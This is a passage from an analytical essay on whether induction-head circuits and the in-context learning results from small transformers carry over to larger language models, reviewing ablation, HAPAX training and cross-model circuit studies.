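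The same method applies to induction heads, where the stages are that a previous-token head writes a record, the induction head matches against it, the induction head copies, and the loss falls. In their large models, Olsson and colleagues measured where the heads attend, whether they copy and how far the loss falls, but not whether the match uses a previous-token head's record or how much of the fall in loss comes from the copying. These two gaps correspond to the implementation and majority claims, respectively.

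As Trott explains the method, a comparison at a late stage can stand in for earlier ones only if any important earlier difference would have to show up there. The token-loss difference is the last stage, so using it to compare the earlier stages requires that a change of mechanism would have altered it.

LaFollette and Shanks (1996), in *Causal Disanalogy I*, set a stricter standard in their critique of animal experiments. A researcher can infer that a target shares a further property with a model only if the known similarities are causal properties, these properties are causally connected to the further property, and there are no causally relevant differences between model and target. They argue that similar function is no reason to assume the third condition holds, because complex systems can achieve the same function by different causal means. Bats and butterflies, for example, both have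 wings, but those wings evolved independently.

This objection applies directly to the implementation claim, since the prefix-matching score measures function, not implementation. It is weaker for language models than for animals, though. LaFollette and Shanks expect hidden differences because species evolved under different pressures, whereas Anthropic trained both its small and large models to predict the next token on roughly the same kinds of text. However, the large models differ from the small ones in known ways that might matter, including MLP layers, many more heads and a different position for the induction heads.

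Requiring that there be no relevant differences would also rule out most extrapolation, in animals and language models alike. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal research that proposes comparative process tracing, starts from the premise that an account of extrapolation must explain how it can succeed even when relevant differences exist. That standard seems more useful here, because a 13-billion-parameter model clearly differs from a two-layer one, and we need to know whether the differences affect the particular claim at issue.

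A weaker version of the inference survives all these objections. The primatologist Frans de Waal held that it is more parsimonious to credit chimpanzees with human-like mental traits, and that this makes such traits more probable than not. Sober doubts that conclusion but accepts that a trait's presence in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it too. Similarly, finding that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models makes it more likely that they do so in large ones, though the comparison alone does not determine how much more likely.

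Small models can also be useful without supporting any firm conclusion about large ones. In a 1995 article, LaFollette and Shanks distinguish models that suggest hypotheses from models used to test causal claims, and regard the former as very valuable for discovery. The small language models suggested a precise hypothesis and a way to recognise the relevant heads in a larger model. The extrapolator's circle is also easier to escape here than in medicine, because it would be unethical to feed aflatoxin to people, whereas the obstacle to ablating heads in large models was the amount of computation required.

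### How likely was a change to begin with?

The even odds in the worked example were arbitrary, and there are reasons to move them in either direction.

Research on universality, the idea that separately trained networks develop the same features and circuits, favours a single mechanism. Olsson and colleagues cite earlier studies of image-recognition networks, which found that many individual units closely matched units in retrained versions of the same network and that the same circuits recurred across architectures. Previous-token heads, one half of the induction circuit, also seem to form in many language models. If networks tend to develop the same solutions, a shared induction circuit is a reasonable first guess. This evidence supports the presence and implementation claims more than the majority claim, because a circuit can recur in every model without being equally important in each.

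The main reason to expect a different mechanism in larger models is that some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow. Jason Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many tasks on which smaller models scored near chance and larger ones did much better in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One possible explanation is that large models acquire mechanisms that small ones lack.

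Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric often creates the apparent jump in ability. Suppose a model scores a point only if it gets all five digits of a sum right, and its errors on different digits are independent. It gets about 3% of sums right at 50% accuracy per digit, 33% at 80%, and 77% at 95%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden gain in arithmetic ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a metric that gives partial credit, the improvement with size became smoother and more predictable.

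Their reply explains many of the reported jumps, but perhaps not all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their overall loss fell below a certain level, even when scored with continuous metrics. It is well established that a metric can produce a jump, but researchers still dispute how many jumps would remain under better metrics.

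The dispute over abrupt abilities matters less to the continuity argument than it might seem, because both sides measure scores, not mechanisms. A score can rise abruptly even when a single mechanism is improving gradually. A smooth average can also hide an abrupt change in a particular skill. Olsson and colleagues note, for example, that the emergence of arithmetic would barely show on a loss curve. Reports of abrupt abilities are a reason to take a change of mechanism seriously, but they do not establish how likely one is.

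Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they lead a researcher to start with a 25% probability of one mechanism instead of 50%. If the curves would rarely look flat after a change (probability 0.1), seeing flat curves raises that figure to 75%. If they would often look flat anyway (probability 0.6), it rises only to 33%. Flat curves can therefore overcome a sceptical starting point, but only if the measurements would probably have revealed a change.

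## Would these measurements have revealed a change of mechanism?

Olsson and colleagues describe a change that their curves could have missed. An induction head finds its target only because an earlier head has recorded something there. Other heads may also rely on earlier ones to decide where to attend, and researchers call all such heads composition heads. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs of an earlier and a later head, while the 40-layer model has about 1.25 million. Most of these pairs probably do nothing useful together, but a large model has room for combinations that a small one doesn't. If all composition heads form during the phase change, then above some model size the other composition heads could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

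### A change that would leave the curves as they are

The numbers below are invented, and they assume that contributions simply add up.

| Contribution to the token-loss difference | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 0.36 nats | 0.20 nats |
| Other composition heads | 0.04 nats | 0.20 nats |
| Total | 0.40 nats | 0.40 nats |

Induction heads account for 90% of the total in the small model but only half in the large one, so the majority claim fails for the large model. Yet the token-loss difference is the same in both. If all the heads form in the same window, both models also show a jump at the same time and the same bump in the loss curve. The large model's induction heads still get high prefix-matching scores, because the score measures where a head attends, not how much that lowers the loss. Only the plot of per-token losses might differ, and only if the other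 heads help with different tokens.

The curves do rule out some versions of this rival explanation. If the other heads formed well after the induction heads, the large model's difference would jump to 0.20 nats and then climb to 0.40. Olsson and colleagues saw no such climb. More than 75% of the final difference develops during the phase change, so at most about 0.10 nats can have been added at other times. The curves would not show whether other heads formed in the same window or slowly took over work that induction heads had done earlier.

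With blended keys, even a one-layer model goes through the phase change, so the change doesn't require a general ability to combine heads across layers. This counts against one form of the rival explanation. But we can't infer from a one-layer model what a 40-layer model does with its many extra heads.

The other heads in the example gain exactly the 0.16 nats that induction heads lose, which would be less of a coincidence if the text itself limited the total gain. When two mechanisms can both predict a repeated name, having both lowers the loss barely more than having one, so their shares can change while the total stays the same. A flat total is also surprising if there is only one mechanism. Olsson and colleagues point out that one would naively expect in-context learning to improve with model size.

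### Why the score barely changes with size

Part of the explanation lies in the subtraction. Let A(i) be the large model's advantage at position i, meaning the small model's loss there minus the large model's. Then

(large model's token-loss difference) − (small model's token-loss difference) = A(500) − A(50)

Suppose the small model's loss falls from 2.3 nats at the 50th token to 1.9 at the 500th, and the large model's falls from 1.6 to 1.2. Both models score 0.4, because the large model's 0.7-nat advantage is the same at both positions and cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. The typical probability assigned to the correct token rises from 10% to 15% in the small model and from 20% to 30% in the large one.

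Anthropic's large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues infer that large models extract a lot of information from the start of a text, perhaps partly because they store more knowledge about the world and need less from the context. Using the first ten tokens well is itself a kind of in-context learning, but the score leaves out this stretch of text, where models of different sizes differ most.

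The team's check with other token positions, described earlier, shows that the constant score doesn't depend on one arbitrary pair. Around the 100th token, small models improve very slightly faster than large ones. Olsson and colleagues interpret this as small models picking up easy cues that large models had already used. But a score measured from any point after the first few tokens still subtracts most of the large models' advantage.

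The 50th token is a better choice when the score is used to detect whether a model has been through the phase change, which is a different task from comparing how models of different sizes use context. Before the phase change, the loss largely stops improving at around that position, and afterwards it keeps falling beyond it.

Olsson and colleagues call the constant score "strange". Large models start from a lower loss, so a further reduction of 0.4 nats is probably harder for them to achieve. The team lists as a caveat that additional mechanisms may be responsible for the score as training goes on. On this reading, a constant score is a reason to expect some change of mechanism. But the team also raises the possibility that context supplies information that models can't easily get in other ways. In that case, the same reduction need not be harder for larger models, and one mechanism could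 produce the same score at every size. The team considers it a mystery why growing ability and growing difficulty would balance so exactly, and the score alone isn't enough to decide between the two readings.

### Training models without a reward for copying

A direct test is to change what training rewards and see which measurements change. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) did this with a training method called HAPAX, which leaves out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted.

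In "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny Susie", the second "Susie" doesn't count, because "Granny Susie" has already occurred. The second "Granny" does count, because "love Granny" is new. More formally, let M contain every position j at which the pair (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) has occurred earlier in the text, and let U contain all the other positions. The loss is then

HAPAX loss = −(1/|U|) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running over U

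Here |U| is the number of positions in U. The model still reads the repeated tokens, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. Training even discourages copying, because every pair that counts is new. If the previous token has appeared before, the token that followed it then is now the wrong prediction.

Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models from the same starting weights on 41.7 billion tokens of text, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX. The mask covered 13.2 billion of these tokens, or 31.7%. To test copying, they gave each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether it produced the 25th. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

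Having fewer tokens to learn from does not alone explain the HAPAX model's weak copying. After 5,000 training steps, a control model with the same number of tokens masked at random copied correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. If the ordinary model still copied about as well at the end of training, the HAPAX model must have reached roughly 30% by then, so some copying came back.

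The HAPAX model did not go through the phase change, as its token-loss difference never jumped and induction heads did not form abruptly. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model only one did, and it took about 1,800 steps to develop. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

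### Few-shot learning without the phase change

The team then tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense, with five examples per prompt. In an abstractive task, the model is meant to produce the answer itself, not copy it from the input. But when a task has few possible answers, the right one often appears in the examples, so the team also ran a version in which no example had the same answer as the new case. They also repeated the comparison with models of 2.8 billion parameters.

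| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary, 1B | HAPAX, 1B | Ordinary, 2.8B | HAPAX, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| Correct answer excluded from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 18.4% | 30.3% |

The billion-parameter models have similar averages overall, but their scores differ widely on some groups of tasks. On three tasks that require classifying or answering questions about whole passages, the ordinary model averaged 39.2% with standard prompts and the HAPAX model 9.4%. On four tasks about word forms and meanings, the HAPAX model scored higher, averaging 39.8% compared with 30.3% for the ordinary model.

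The HAPAX model's lead in the second version also needs careful interpretation. When the task is to label a review as positive or negative, excluding the correct answer leaves only the wrong label in the examples. The ordinary model's accuracy dropped from 64.6% to 2.7%, which suggests that it copied the wrong label. A model that avoids copying has an advantage on this task even if it understands the task no better. The word-form and translation tasks give a cleaner comparison, because excluding the answer made almost no difference to them. The HAPAX model did better on both groups, though its average on translation was only 6.1%, against 4.3% for the ordinary model.

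Few-shot learning also improved later than the phase change. In two additional runs, the ordinary models' token-loss difference peaked at 0.45 nats after 1,600 steps and then settled at about 0.42, close to the level Olsson and colleagues found. Each step used roughly 2.1 million tokens, so the peak came after about 3.4 billion, within the window of 2.5 to 5 billion. But when the examples excluded the correct answer, average accuracy on the abstractive tasks stayed below 3% until step 3,000, or about 6.3 billion tokens. It then rose in the ordinary and HAPAX models together, even though only the ordinary models had gone through the phase change.

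### What the token-loss difference tracks

In those additional runs, the HAPAX models' token-loss difference stayed near zero for the first 1,800 steps and then became negative, meaning that the models predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. The mask probably explains this, because repeated pairs become more common as a text continues and HAPAX trains the model to expect something else.

Şahin and colleagues also recomputed the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts, the ordinary model's token-loss difference no longer jumped and did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's. They conclude that the usual measure mainly reflects copying, and they recommend the restricted version for tracking abstractive learning.

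This result is evidence both for and against the continuity argument. If in-context learning means the token-loss difference, the result supports the view that copying produces most of it, in models larger than any that Olsson and colleagues ablated. It also counts against the split of 0.20 and 0.20 nats in the invented example. If half the jump had come from composition heads that help with tokens no induction head could copy, part of the jump should have remained on the restricted texts, but it didn't.

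A narrower version of the rival explanation is still possible. The mask removes the reward for predicting a repeated pair, whatever mechanism makes the prediction, so the experiment links the jump to repeated text but doesn't identify which heads use it. Other heads that predict repeated tokens could still make a large share of these predictions. Separating the heads' contributions requires ablation.

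If in-context learning means few-shot accuracy, the HAPAX result counts against the third premise. The HAPAX models learned abstractive tasks about as well as ordinary models did, even though their token-loss difference was below zero. A large model could therefore acquire a new way of doing such tasks without visibly changing its token-loss difference. The constant difference of 0.4 nats across sizes is good evidence that all the models learned to exploit repetition, but very weak evidence about how they learn from examples.

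### How far the HAPAX result reaches

The main comparison is based on one training run per method. Two additional runs showed the same pattern, with one or two heads above 0.8 in the HAPAX models and eight or nine in the ordinary ones. These runs used different numerical precision and hardware, so they are not exact repetitions, but it is reassuring that the pattern held.

Low accuracy is a more serious limitation. Both billion-parameter models did poorly on most of the tasks, and Şahin and colleagues acknowledge that abilities requiring larger models or more complex reasoning may develop differently. The 2.8-billion-parameter models partly address this limitation. When the examples excluded the correct answer, the HAPAX model did better on all 29 tasks where the difference was significant. It is about the size of the second-largest model in Anthropic's series but less than a quarter the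 size of the largest.

HAPAX also weakened induction heads without eliminating them, so the remaining ones might have supported some of the abstractive learning. A stricter billion-parameter version suppressed copying further by also treating similar tokens as repeats, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It masked 52.5% of the tokens and reduced copying accuracy by 89% relative to the ordinary model. Average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9% with standard prompts, about half the ordinary model's. Abstractive learning might therefore depend partly on induction heads, but the stricter mask also removes much other useful training signal. Some abilities barely changed. For example, the strict model named 29.1% of capitals correctly, against 29.6% for the ordinary model.

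The experiment shows that abstractive learning can develop without the phase change. But in ordinary training, a model has induction heads available, and abstractive learning may still build on them.

### Many abrupt changes can make a smooth average

New mechanisms may also go unnoticed because each one is small. In 2023, Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed a simple account of this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network's knowledge and skills come in separate units, or "quanta", which the network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most frequently useful units first. If the share of predictions that depend on unit k is proportional to k^−(α+1), then a network with the first n units has an average loss of about

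L(n) ≈ a + C × n^−α

Here a is the loss on a token when the network has the unit it needs, and C and α are positive constants. The network acquires each unit all at once, yet the average loss falls along a smooth curve.

If α is 1, for example, the first unit matters for 61% of predictions, the tenth for 0.6% and the hundredth for 0.006%. Acquiring the first would produce an obvious drop in the loss, but the drop from acquiring the hundredth would be too small to notice. Induction heads would be among the early units, since their formation leaves a visible bump. The absence of later bumps would then mean only that no later unit was as widely useful.

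Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial puzzles that occurred with different frequencies. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, while their average loss fell smoothly. In language models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at a particular model size, but on others it fell gradually. In 2025, Ren, Nichani and colleagues proved a similar result for simple two-layer networks in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. These networks learn each part of their target abruptly, but the transitions happen at different times and add up to a smooth curve. Smooth curves are therefore compatible with many abrupt changes, but it is still a hypothesis that the abilities of language models come in discrete units.

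In the invented example, the other heads' 0.20 nats could consist of a hundred contributions of 0.002 nats, each too small to stand out on a curve that reaches 0.40. That would explain a smooth curve, but the token-loss difference is also flat. For the total to stay at 0.40 nats, the new contributions would have to replace some of what induction heads did. Alternatively, new mechanisms might help about equally at the 50th and 500th tokens, in which case they would not show up in the score, however much they lowered the overall loss. The large models' nearly constant advantage after the first few tokens is consistent with this second possibility.

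### Do several measurements agree independently?

A defender of the continuity argument can reply that it rests on several results: the jump, the bump in the loss curve, the turn in the plot and the formation of induction heads. A change of mechanism would be very unlikely to leave all four unaffected. How unlikely depends on whether each result could have changed without the others.

Three of the four changes (the bump, the jump and the turn) are calculated from the models' losses, and the jump and the turn use the same 10,000 texts. Olsson and colleagues also set the boundaries of the phase change by how fast the token-loss difference was changing, so the jump falls inside them by construction. The bump, the turn and the new heads did not have to fall there, so it is a real finding that they did.

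The plot is the most sensitive of the three measurements because it depends on which tokens a model predicts well. A mechanism that helped with different tokens could have put the large models on a different path, but the change could also have been in a direction that the two-dimensional plot doesn't show. A mechanism that helped with the same tokens would not have changed the path at all.

Prefix-matching scores are arguably the most independent of these measurements, because they come from a separate test on random tokens. In a failed experiment before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues penalised models for the attention pattern of induction heads. The models' prefix-matching scores fell, but they still learned to repeat random text by attending one position away from the usual place. A model's copying can therefore look normal even when its heads work differently. If Anthropic's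 large models had copied in this way, Olsson and colleagues would have seen this particular change in the prefix-matching scores.

Agreement between the losses and the head scores is therefore good evidence that models of every size learn to copy and have heads with the usual attention pattern. It is much weaker evidence about how the copying is divided within the model. When Şahin and colleagues removed the reward for copying, the jump disappeared and the heads weakened together, as expected if both reflect a single development in training, so the four similarities are closer to one piece of evidence for the majority claim than to four.

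There were also visible signs of change, despite the rhetorical question that Olsson and colleagues put to doubters. By scoring individual heads, the team found the earlier position of induction heads in large models, the less sharp distribution of scores and the anti-copying heads. The token-loss difference reveals none of these.

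## Is the induction circuit built the same way in small and large models?

Researchers don't fully understand the induction circuit in small models, which limits how precisely they can test whether it is built the same way in large ones. In the Redwood Research replication described earlier, simple rules accounted for 99% of the previous-token head's effect but only about three quarters of the induction head's. Still, the part they understand implies that induction heads should depend on previous-token heads, and researchers can check for this in larger models.

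### One behaviour, two designs

In the earlier example, "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", an induction head of the standard design finds "Susie" because that word's position holds a record that "Granny" came before it.

A second design, called pointer arithmetic, finds "Susie" by its position. It needs token vectors that encode position, which GPT-2 provides by adding a learned position code to each token's vector at the start. At the final "Granny", an earlier head attends to the first "Granny" because the two tokens are identical, and copies that token's code for position 1. The later head's query converts this code into the code for position 2, so the head attends to the token there, "Susie". Olsson and colleagues saw signs of this design in GPT-2.

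Ablation could distinguish the two designs, which the prefix-matching score cannot do. Removing the previous-token heads should disable the standard design but not pointer arithmetic, which depends instead on a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token (a duplicate-token head).

Most of the comparisons below use Pythia, a series of open models of different sizes trained on the same text. Pythia models encode position by rotating the queries and keys inside each head instead of adding a position code to the token vectors, which makes pointer arithmetic harder for them to use. If the circuit looks uniform across Pythia sizes, this shared position encoding may be part of the reason.

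#### Small changes of settings, different algorithms

A small change can be enough to make a network learn a different method, as a study of a much simpler task shows. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 11 + 3 = 2. The networks learned to represent numbers as points on circles, but did not all add them the same way.

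Networks using the "Clock" algorithm multiply the coordinates of the two points, which adds their angles:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Networks using the "Pizza" algorithm average the two points instead. The midpoint between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1 o'clock, and doubling 1 gives the answer, 2. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other, like 3 and 9, because the midpoint is then the centre of the dial and has no direction. The networks solve this by combining several circles, on which different pairs of numbers are opposite.

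Both algorithms solve the task, and the networks learned them from the same training data. Changing a network's width, or how far its attention could vary with the input, was enough to switch it to the other algorithm, and some networks ran both in parallel. Anthropic's full-scale models differ in width, depth and number of heads, so similar training data alone doesn't guarantee that they share a circuit.

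#### Different circuits at the same size

Networks trained with the same settings can also develop different designs. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained six language models, each with eight layers and 51 million parameters, on children's stories. Xu reports that the models differed only in their random seeds. Some of the training texts contained a secret codeword that the models had to retrieve later in the same text.

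In one model, accuracy depended mostly on four heads in the first layer. Ablating them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating all 32 heads in the last two layers left it at 83%. In another model, accuracy also depended on late heads. Ablating four of them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%, and ablating the same first-layer heads as in the other model cut it to 25%.

The first-layer heads cannot be using the induction circuit, because a first-layer head has no record of what came before each token, although Xu describes them as matching the pattern of induction-style retrieval. They may instead have learned to recognise the codewords, of which there were only 512. On harder prompts, with longer gaps and distracting tokens, the model that also used late heads reached 66% accuracy and the other model reached 33%. The difference in design may have caused this gap, but two models are too few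 to show that it did.

These results give a baseline for comparisons across size. If two models of the same size can retrieve a word in different ways, a difference between one small model and one large model may have nothing to do with size. Olsson and colleagues trained each of their models only once, so their study could not have distinguished the effect of size from variation between training runs.

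### Do induction heads in larger models rely on previous-token heads?

The most direct evidence for the claim that the circuit is built the same way at different sizes comes from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used the weights to measure how strongly a head's keys draw on the output of earlier previous-token heads. Heads with the attention pattern of induction heads had significantly stronger connections of this kind than other heads in the same layers (p ≤ 0.0083). Olsson and colleagues published a comparable measurement only for their small models, so this one extends the evidence to models up to about a ninth the size of their largest.

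Weights can show that a connection exists, but not that the model depends on it. Xu tested this dependence by ablation in three models that use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only some of its 7 billion parameters at a time. Xu gave each model 2,000 sequences in which a random token A was followed by B and then appeared again at the end, and checked whether the model's top prediction was B.

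Removing the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy from 4.05% to zero in Pythia, from 1% to zero in OLMo and from 4.8% to 0.3% in OLMoE. The standard design predicts this drop. But accuracy was already very low before the removal. OLMo's 1% corresponds to 20 correct answers, so even slight general damage to the model might have removed them.

The controls do not settle this. Xu also ablated random heads from the same layers, which lowered accuracy only in OLMoE, to 1.3%. But Xu apparently reused these control figures from a separate test that removed three or four induction heads. The figures are identical, even though the two tests removed different numbers of heads from different layers. The effects of random ablations can also vary widely. As a control for removing 11 induction heads from Pythia 1B, Xu removed eight random selections of heads, and accuracy ranged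 from 0.65% to 28.3%.

The ablations are therefore weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the weights. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that induction heads use previous-token heads in models of around a billion parameters.

### The same roles, filled by different heads

A circuit can keep its overall plan while the heads that carry it out change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, examined this in Pythia models using the indirect object identification task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word.

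The circuit for this task has three stages. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the wrong one. Induction heads are one part of this circuit, and the study tests whether the whole circuit persists across model sizes.

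For each stage of the circuit, Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads with the expected role and compared the effect with that of disabling every head that could have contributed. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70% in the final stage. These shares stayed stable over the rest of training, even though individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, for example, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The circuits also differed slightly between model sizes, with only the 160-million-parameter one lacking duplicate-token heads.

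Tigges and colleagues conclude that studies of small models can inform work on larger ones, but they studied only one model family and expect more complex tasks might give different results. Xu repeated the task across families in a companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), using the same three models as before. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating each type of head.

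| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE each depend most on a different type of head. They use about the same number of parameters per token, so size cannot explain the differences. Pythia and OLMo differ in architecture and training data. OLMo and OLMoE had similar training data, but only OLMoE uses experts.

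The Pythia column also seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which name-movers were central to the circuit. The two studies define name-movers differently, which probably explains part of the conflict. Xu selected five heads only by where they attend, but a head can attend to the right name without supplying the answer. Tigges and colleagues also required that removing a head harm the model's performance, and they counted copy-suppression heads in the same stage.

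### Many diagrams of one circuit

Researchers can draw quite different diagrams of the same circuit, even within one model. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied how the five Pythia models complete a repeated sequence of random words. Each prompt contained five words and a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target.

An automated method called ACDC identified the circuit. For each connection between two components, ACDC replaces the information passing along it with what would have passed on a corrupted prompt, where random words replace the repeated ones. If the model's output barely changes, ACDC discards the connection. The remaining connections are the circuit.

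The team ran this procedure under five conditions, four using words from different frequency ranges and one using a mixture of all four ranges. They repeated it three times per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits. They then tested how well each model did with only the connections common to all five conditions. The last column shows the share of the full circuit's accuracy that remained.

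| Model | Possible connections | Share kept in the circuit | Accuracy retained by the common connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 71% |
| Pythia 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 67% |
| Pythia 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 53% |
| Pythia 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 45% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 14% |

The figures of 71% and 14% each measure how much five circuits from a single model have in common, so the fall between them doesn't show how much circuitry small and large models share. Having more connections to choose from doesn't fully explain the fall, because Pythia 1.4B retained much less than Pythia 410M despite having the same number of layers and heads.

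The connections outside the common set were largely interchangeable. Those that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections that ACDC had selected only for rare words helped with common words nearly as much. Even under identical conditions, repeated searches of the 1.4-billion-parameter model found circuits that shared only 21–27% of their connections, yet each circuit worked just as well on the others' test data.

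Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If several routes can carry the same information, the model doesn't need any particular one, and slight differences between prompts can change which ones ACDC keeps. Comparing two models' diagrams connection by connection could therefore show large differences even if both models followed the same steps.

To check whether their test could detect different mechanisms, the team also ran it on small transformers they had trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Ablations had already confirmed that six of these models used attention heads for copying and MLP layers for the table. In all six, components specific to one task gave no benefit on the other, so the test can detect a real difference in mechanism.

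The team also took a model's internal state from a prompt with words of one frequency and inserted it into a run with words of another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time. This shows that these models handle rare and common words in the same way. Researchers cannot run the same test directly between models of different sizes, because the internal state is a vector of 512 numbers in the smallest model and 2,048 in the largest.

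The circuits in small and large models are centred on the same types of head. In every model, previous-token heads were overrepresented among the components common to all conditions. Heads with the induction attention pattern were also overrepresented among these components in every model above 70 million parameters. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, all 25 heads with that pattern were common to all conditions.

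### Why counts of induction heads disagree

If the circuit were the same in every respect, it might also use a similar number of heads at each model size. Xu reports similar numbers across sizes, with 3 to 11 induction heads in models from 124 million to 1 billion parameters. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports many more in Pythia models but few in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Heads in total | Induction heads (Xu) | Ablations for 80% damage (Venkatesh) |
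|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 144 | 3–6 | |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | | More than 20 |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | |
| OLMoE | 256 | 4 | |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | | 22 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | | 6 |

The two columns measure different things. Xu counts the heads whose attention to the correct position is at least 50 times a baseline for other positions. The count depends heavily on that threshold. In Pythia 1B, three heads qualify at 50, six at 30, and eleven at 10. Xu then checks that removing the selected heads eliminates most of the model's correct answers, which is a weak test when only 1–16% of its answers were correct to begin with.

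Venkatesh instead removes heads one at a time until the damage to the model's performance on the task, measured by its loss, reaches 80%. If many weaker heads can partly make up for the strongest ones, this procedure has to remove the weaker heads too. It took 22 ablations in Pythia 1.4B, which is close to the 25 heads with the induction attention pattern that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in the same model. The definitions differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that Pythia models have a broad group of such heads and that Xu's threshold selects the sharpest.

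#### Pythia 160M

Whether a model appears to have an induction circuit also depends on the prompt. Venkatesh finds no working induction circuit in Pythia 160M, whose loss on the repeated token was worse than chance. Xu used similar prompts, with one repeated token as the cue, and measured 4.7% accuracy in the same model. Removing two heads reduced this to 0.05%. Bayat Makou and colleagues used five repeated words as the cue, and the model completed the sequence correctly at least 92.9% of the time. The model can therefore copy, but one repeated token among random ones is a poor cue. A researcher who tested only single-token cues might have concluded that induction appears somewhere between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

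#### Architecture, training data or size?

Venkatesh attributes the contrast between Pythia and Qwen2.5 to their attention designs. In Pythia, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values and differ only in their queries. Damage to a shared set affects every head in the group.

Sharing keys and values also makes the counts hard to compare. In Qwen2.5 7B, the 28 heads in each layer share four sets of keys and values, so seven heads use each set. If every ablation disabled a shared set, six ablations would affect up to 42 heads, more than the 28 in Pythia 6.9B. The circuit would then be concentrated in a few shared sets, but it could still involve many heads.

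The number of heads ablated rises from 22 to 28 as the Pythia models grow, but falls from 5.7% to 2.7% as a share of all heads, because Pythia 6.9B has far more of them. Venkatesh interprets the rise as a sign that the circuit spreads out in larger models, but it doesn't clearly show this.

Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenization and other details of training. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. Some evidence suggests that a circuit can be concentrated without it. OLMo 1B does not share keys and values between heads, yet removing two of its heads eliminated 95% of its correct answers on Xu's test.

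The single-author preprint also reports one of its other results inconsistently. For factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is", one passage gives eight as the number of ablations Qwen2.5 0.5B needs, but the results table and another passage give one. This doesn't directly affect the induction counts, but it is a reason to wait for a replication before relying on them.

Model size is a poor predictor of how many heads are involved in induction. Pythia 410M has more induction heads than Pythia 1B on Xu's measure, and OLMo and Pythia models of the same size differ in how many heads contribute to induction. Small and large models may follow the same steps, but the number of heads involved has to be measured in each model.

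### From a small model's circuit to a larger one's

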